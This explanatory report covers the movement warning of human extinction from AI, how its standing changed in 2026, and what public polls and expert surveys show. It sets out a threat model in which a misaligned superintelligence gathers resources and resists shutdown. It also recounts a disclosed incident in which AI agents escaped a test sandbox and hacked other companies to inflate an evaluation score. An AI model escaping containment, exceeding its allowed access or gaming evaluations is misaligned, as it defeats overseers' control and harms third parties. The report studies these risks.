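# Warnings of human extinction from AI: how outsiders respond, and why some advocates take extreme positions

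## Who warns of extinction from AI, and how their standing changed

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A small network of researchers, writers, funders and campaigners has argued since the early 2000s that extinction from AI is likely enough to need urgent action. This extinction-risk movement is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers harms such as fraud and cyberattacks. The movement had few listeners outside its own circles until September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Within days, people were discussing the subject on late-night television and in church Bible study groups.

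### The claim in outline

AI companies openly aim to build systems that match people at every kind of task, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes in *The Problem* (2024). Such a system could do AI research, so it could help build a more capable successor, which could build a better one still. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Its hypothetical end point is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work.

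The danger comes from the goals such a system might have. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its behaviour looks right, rather than by writing out its goals, and a system can behave well in every test while having goals that nobody intended. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend, even when it is smarter than they are. If alignment fails in a superintelligence, the argument continues, the system would have reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal. It could do this without malice, and people would not get a second attempt at alignment because they could not out-plan it.

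Those who accept the argument disagree a good deal about the odds. The institute's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)". The estimate means little unless the speaker specifies the exact outcome, time span and conditions, and Hinton's figure is usually quoted without a time span.

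### The groups

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is the oldest organisation in the movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded it in 2000 under another name. The rationalists, a community devoted to clear reasoning, formed largely around his essays. MIRI's current president, Nate Soares, thinks that superintelligence built with methods anything like today's would almost certainly kill everyone.

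Much of the money came from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and act on it. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, traces their movement to Oxford University and describes how an effort to bring reason to philanthropy became a concern with threats to humanity's long-term survival. Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2026. The most influential of them are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Their grants trained people who took jobs in universities, think tanks, the federal government and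 the AI companies themselves. Both men were also early investors in Anthropic, as the movement's opponents often point out.

Safety staff at the AI companies share many of the movement's fears, but many of them believe that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, and that it is better for careful people to build it. The two groups also overlap. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has also been a fellow at MIRI.

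The campaigning groups are newer. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, and its volunteers hold lawful demonstrations and lobby for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems. Stop AI, a much smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. ControlAI, a British nonprofit led by Andrea Miotti, lobbies politicians and pays popular video makers to spread its message. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 had drawn just over 8,000.

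People who warn of extinction from AI have no formal membership, as Frazier pointed out, and the group's boundaries are unclear. In October 2026 a Marketplace reporter attended a picnic that an organiser had deliberately placed between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. A protester who wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development shared a blanket with a man who wanted companies regulated like the keepers of dangerous animals, and a software researcher who supported an international slowdown but saw no need to mention the end of the world to justify it. Outsiders sometimes call all such people "doomers", usually as an insult.

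### From mailing lists to the national news

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, people discussed the argument mainly on mailing lists for enthusiasts of future technology, and from 2009, mainly on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the academic case for it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which some technology executives read.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought these warnings a far larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No company did, and Frazier concluded a year later that the letter had won headlines but done nothing to slow AI's momentum. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement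 on AI Extinction Risk*. In a single 22-word sentence, its signatories called for the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice worries about the most severe risks. This worked, and the signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But the statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so two people could sign it and agree on little else. Yudkowsky and Soares were far more definite in their book of September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

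The next large shift followed an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into other companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

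On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, in case one became necessary. Many signers did not want a pause, according to a policy expert cited in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

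Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator close to the movement who publishes as thezvi, argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this vagueness was deliberate and right, because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Soares complained of "softpedaling" and would have preferred the signers to admit that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%. Mowshowitz also passed on a rough tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The letter is good evidence that many insiders fear losing control of the pace, but weaker evidence of how many expect extinction.

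Jacob Coxon was more explicit when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI, where he had worked on pretraining, the stage of building a model that gives it its basic abilities. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press voice the same fear in private. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Hubinger, still an Anthropic employee, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* covers the exchange at length.

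Both men were warning about future systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN that today's systems are not intelligent enough to cause extinction, as International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Others soon supported them. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, wrote that the more senior the employee, the greater the concern. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who co-wrote an influential safety paper with Amodei in 2016, said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, was sceptical and suspected that some of the messaging was marketing ahead of the two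 companies' stock listings, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

The posts drew hundreds of millions of views. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that parents stopped a congressman at a school hockey game to ask what was going on, and that readership of Wikipedia's article on the subject rose tenfold. "The message never broke containment until now," Soares said. He sold more books that Wednesday than he usually sells in a week.

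Amodei followed within days with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging companies to slow down because capabilities were outrunning safeguards. Other major developers backed him, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. President Donald Trump rejected the idea and treated AI as a contest with China, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

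On 30 November Amodei published a second part. He proposed laws that would, among other things, require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Mowshowitz still judged Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

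### Four measures of marginality

Whether the movement is marginal depends on whether it is judged by its membership, its acceptance among experts, public agreement with it, or its effect on policy. These have changed at different speeds.

In 2015, perhaps a few dozen people worked full time on extinction risk from AI, in a handful of institutes. By 2023 there were several hundred, and the campaigning groups were just starting. The number in late 2026 is certainly larger, though nobody has a reliable count. The 1,324 letter-signers should not be added to it, since many of them want only the option of a slowdown. The signers made up only about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

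Expert acceptance is harder to judge because the claim experts are responding to keeps changing. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and many of his colleagues agreed. After the 2023 statement, it was difficult to call the concern ignorant, given who had signed. Yet in September 2026, the week Coxon resigned, the Journal's reporters still described the view that AI *will* lead to extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts. That is compatible with Hubinger's post, in which he wrote that AI *could* kill everyone but gave odds that make survival much more likely. People can therefore call the movement fringe or mainstream, depending on which of these two claims they cite.

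Pollsters rarely asked about extinction from AI in 2015. By 2023 they asked often, and many people said they were worried. In April 2026 the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans now working on AI safety, told the Inquirer that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Six months later Senator Bernie Sanders cited a figure that 73% of Americans feared AI could threaten human survival, according to *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ. Both findings could be true, because people can fear a risk that has low salience, meaning it is rarely on their minds and has little effect on what they do.

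The movement had little influence on policy at first. A White House report of October 2016 dismissed long-term worries about superintelligence as having little bearing on current policy. In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm.

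In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), though Trump remains president, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). By December 2026 the movement had some influence on what companies did voluntarily, but its central proposal was still in committee. The companies' support may also be limited. Charlie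 Bullock of the policy group LawAI pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had lobbied for would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

### Three senses of "extreme"

An extreme position is one far from what most people hold at the time. People apply the word to the movement's beliefs, demands and tactics. Soares's near-certainty of extinction is an extreme belief. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI, with prison for violators, is an extreme demand. Throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, as someone did in 2026, is an extreme tactic.

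People with extreme beliefs about AI don't always use extreme methods. Hubinger gives odds of human extinction that would horrify most people, yet he works for a company that builds the technology. Soares's belief is far more extreme than Hubinger's, but he spreads it by writing books. How extreme a demand seems also depends on when it is made. In March 2023, no AI company would accept a six-month pause in the largest training runs. By December 2026, Anthropic had voluntarily delayed a training run and members of Congress were sponsoring a permanent ban. A campaigner who had asked for the same six-month pause in both years would have moved much closer to the middle without changing her mind.

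## What opinion polls show about the public

In the autumn of 2026 most Americans told pollsters they were worried that AI could threaten human survival, and about a third rated the danger as high. But when asked which issues mattered most to them, very few Americans mentioned AI.

### The polls of September and October 2026

The 73% figure that Senator Sanders cited comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. The pollsters asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of those surveyed, 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, and 25% not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

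The extinction-risk movement's central argument is about autonomous systems, but not all of these people have that danger in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The 73% could therefore include people who were thinking of terrorists with an AI-designed virus.

Quinnipiac also offered four options for how fast AI companies should go. Of those polled, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. An earlier CBS News poll, published in mid-September, also found more support for slowing down than for stopping. Most respondents in that poll also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

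In a Politico poll on 13–15 September, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults online how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Of those asked, 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026), while 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

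In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans to rate the risk of several possible harms from the growth of AI. Among respondents, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions and 54% that inequality would rise. Extinction came last, with 33% seeing a high risk, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

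Democrats worry more than Republicans about extinction, but the gap varies between polls. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to answer "almost certain". Many Trump voters therefore hold a fear that he has called a hoax. Younger people are more pessimistic about AI in general. In the ABC poll, 65% of those under 30 said it was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

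### How far wording moves the figure

Quinnipiac's 73% and ABC's 33% come from polls of the same population a few weeks apart. Nothing suggests that opinion fell sharply in between, so the 40-point gap must come largely from the questions. Quinnipiac asked how people felt about something that could happen, and ABC asked how big the risk was. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk at more than 10%, could truthfully say both that he was very concerned and that extinction was unlikely.

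The three polls' results are much closer together when only the strongest answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned; in Politico's, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain; and in ABC's, 33% saw a high risk. Roughly a third of American adults therefore took the danger very seriously in autumn 2026. The rest of the headline majorities chose milder answers such as "somewhat" or "moderate", which people with no settled view also choose.

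Even two questions about likelihood can give very different results. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). When the political magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Polling registered voters rather than all adults can hardly explain a gap of 26 points. One possible reason is that people can take "destroy humanity" to mean ruining the way we live, whereas "go extinct" has only one meaning.

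The share of people who point to AI is lowest when they have to choose between dangers. In a 2023 survey of Americans, an estimated 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war.

Support for a pause also depends on the alternatives offered. Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing and continuing AI development, and 48% chose to pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac's respondents could also choose to slow development, and 30% supported stopping it. Campaigners for a halt and AI companies opposed to one can therefore each quote a poll that appears to support them.

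### Whether September 2026 changed minds

Because wording matters this much, only a repeated question can show whether opinion has changed. The longest such series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. (The 2021 wording was slightly different.)

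| Survey date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose 14 points in the months after ChatGPT's release and has barely changed in the three years since. The question is about daily life rather than extinction, and the latest poll was taken before the events of September 2026.

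Two other pollsters each asked the same question before and after those events. In late September, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which the pollster described as little changed since March. Quinnipiac University Poll's earlier release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that views had already been souring by March. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the four days to 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September sample was 1,277 people. If the August sample was about as large, the three-point rise could easily be due to chance.

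SmarterArticles, by contrast, writes that belief in the danger "rose on cue" in September. But the post compares YouGov's 53% with Politico's 63%, which come from different firms asking different questions. A better comparison, though still an imperfect one, is with a 2023 poll for a group that favours AI regulation, in which 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026, on a similar question about what could happen, is no higher.

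Attention did change, with 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll saying they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The evidence so far suggests that the news in September drew many people's attention to a worry they already had but changed few minds about AI in general. None of the repeated questions were about extinction, so the results would not show a rise in that belief.

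Polls in 2025 found that most Americans wanted AI developed cautiously. In May, 77% said in an Axios Harris poll that businesses should get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). In a December Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten favoured developing AI carefully over advancing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

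Some worries have grown over a longer period. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Pew's figure hardly moved over the same period, which may mean that people who were already concerned became more so. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year.

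### Why agreement is not salience

The Argument's poll has the clearest evidence that people can agree with the warning without treating AI as a top issue. In the poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, only about 2% both expected extinction and listed AI. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of all other voters. The figures are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly any more likely to prioritize AI.

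Part of the explanation is that the pollster raises the subject. Someone who has not thought about AI for months can still answer sincerely when asked whether it might threaten human survival, then forget about it. Open questions avoid this problem because respondents have to name the subject themselves. In October 2025, the same month as YouGov's 53% result, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important issue in their own words. The economy came first with 36%, followed by politics, immigration and social issues. Climate came last on the published list with 2%, and AI did not appear on it. A second round a week later had similar results (Napolitan News Service, 2025).

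Responses on climate change show how much difference it makes to prompt people with a list of topics. In October 2026 Gallup read 1,057 registered voters a list of 11 topics. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. Climate change ranked last, but 29% of voters still called it extremely important to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. Voters can call every topic on a list extremely important, but they can name only one when asked which is the most important.

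AI can also rank high when pollsters include it among the options. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears included items on AI for the first time in April 2026, when it questioned 1,221 adults. Harm from AI to the political process ranked third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, and harm from AI to the economy ranked seventh, according to the Greek outlet Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Government corruption ranked first. In September, Emerson College's pollsters found that AI regulation was among the more important factors in people's voting decisions, according to NDTV's *Trump, Iran, Economy*.

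Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to whatever an interviewer proposes, can inflate agreement further. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) found that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. Both statements can be true, but the overlap shows how readily people accept statements about AI. Acquiescence is less of a problem for Quinnipiac's survival question, which offered two levels of concern and two of unconcern.

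Agreeing with a survey statement also doesn't require people to act on it. In the YouGov survey where 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles contrasts such majorities with the roughly 300 people who marched through King's Cross in London in February 2026, in what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest yet. The comparison is a little unfair, because frightened people may stay at home if they feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told an Associated Press reporter that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, then said he could do nothing to control where AI went. His comments appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which reports that 64% of respondents to an October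 poll thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

September's news did not make AI the top election issue. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that the economy led in Pew's October survey. When Pew let voters answer in their own words, government ethics came second with 9%, according to NDTV, so AI can have scored at most 9%. On the eve of the midterms, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs were still well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. The same article cited a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. For many voters, AI is now a local issue about noise, electricity and land, and politicians can respond to that without taking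 a view on extinction.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April 2026 only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Alec Tyson, the lead pollster at Ipsos Public Affairs, said in an article carried by techyes that people have room for only a few top issues and that a new one has to be acute to become one of them. Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion could move fast. He compares this to abortion, where polls gave little hint of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

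AI was not a leading concern in other countries either when Gallup asked people in 107 countries, between March and October 2025, to name their country's most important problem in their own words. On average 23% named the economy, more than twice the share for work, politics or security, the next most common answers, according to the Greek outlet Newsbomb's *Gallup*. In Ireland 57% named the economy or affordability, according to WTOP News' *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026). The question did not mention AI, so the results don't show how many people would agree that it might cause extinction.

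### Trust in the people who build AI

Americans have little faith in the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% said they had no trust in them at all, 29% said not so much, and 3% said a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. People were already suspicious of the companies' motives in May, when big majorities in a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power and replace human workers, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

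No obvious alternative has broad public support. Two-thirds of people in that May survey doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately, and 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) in July that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. When Fox asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, the tech industry itself came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments and Congress.

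People can distrust AI executives and still think their warnings are sincere. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Someone who thinks an executive is sincere about the danger may trust him even less for building the technology anyway. The question covered only AI leaders, and the public may judge PauseAI's volunteers or effective altruists quite differently.

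## What surveys and forecasting exercises show about experts

Most AI researchers who answer surveys put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and a large minority put it at 10% or more. Only a small minority think it likely. Forecasters with good track records give much lower odds than specialists in AI risk, and months of organised debate between the two groups have changed hardly anyone's mind.

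### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The figure people quote most often is a 5% chance of extinction. It comes from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the autumn 2023 survey. The researchers emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

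| Respondents estimated the probability of | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because some people gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks.

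The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, but it should be no higher. The first question covers extinction from AI by any route, and losing control of AI is only one of those routes. Different people answered the two questions, so the respondents were inconsistent as a group but not individually. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. The gap between the medians also exaggerates how much the answers differed. People tend to give such estimates in round numbers, so the median moves from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or higher. Across the three questions, that share ranged only from 41.2% to 51.4%.

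Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. One in ten respondents gave these outcomes 25% or more. Although 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

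Other answers suggest that researchers accept some steps of the movement's argument more readily than others. Fifty-four percent called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. They also rated how likely it was that some advanced AI systems might have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median respondent thought only one trait, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not, and the case for extinction depends heavily on that trait.

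### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from the "AI-doomer" perspective and that some made respondents assume high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding, which has included money from Effective Altruism Funds and Dustin Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

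Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the fourth question but not to the three in the table, which respondents could answer without assuming that such machines will exist. Van Erven is right that the questions are vague. But the one question that specifies a mechanism, loss of control, had a higher median than the others, so vagueness may not have inflated the results.

The response rate was 15%, so the survey could mislead if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, addresses this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit when extinction came up. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.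 Their median was 5%, the same as the overall median. Committed campaigners are unlikely to be in that group, so they can't be the reason the overall figure is so high.

Some imbalances remain in the sample, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, but gave higher odds of extinction. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Who chooses to become an AI researcher may also affect the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

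Grace writes that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please any particular donor, and that much of it goes to paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. Funders' interests are a good reason to inspect the questions closely, but they don't show that any answer is wrong.

A more serious problem is that people may not be able to put meaningful numbers on such an event at all. In a separate experiment in 2023, researchers gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than estimates given when the question was asked in the usual way. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, and argues that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would type 0% or 1%,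 not 5%.

She may be right, but her respondents were inconsistent on other subjects. As a group they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The median of 5% is therefore good evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously, but not that the true risk is anywhere near 5%. AI Impacts is similarly modest, claiming that the results disprove the old assumption that nobody working in AI is worried.

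Headlines also tend to leave out the second half of the question, about permanent and severe disempowerment. Grace acknowledges that the survey can't distinguish people who meant literal extinction from those who imagined humanity surviving without power, and thinks the share who meant extinction may be low.

### Later surveys

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* presents results from an unnamed survey of researchers in December 2024, probably the same one. A quarter put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or lower, the median was 10%, and a quarter said 25% or higher. That median is double one figure from 2023 but equal to the 10% that respondents gave that year when the question mentioned loss of control, so the comparison depends on which wording the later figure reflects. Hanania concludes that outsiders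 have no consensus to defer to, because the field can't agree on anything.

Opinion about the pace of AI may have changed more. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions and may have sampled different groups, so the size of any change is uncertain.

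Experts also give high numbers in surveys about "catastrophe", a word that can cover events much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if business went on as usual. But a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so someone could agree with all of these estimates and still think extinction impossible.

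### Why another survey found only 3%

Critics of the movement often cite a survey in which just 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* attributes it to Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and three colleagues at University College London, who asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (11%), general misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job displacement (7%).

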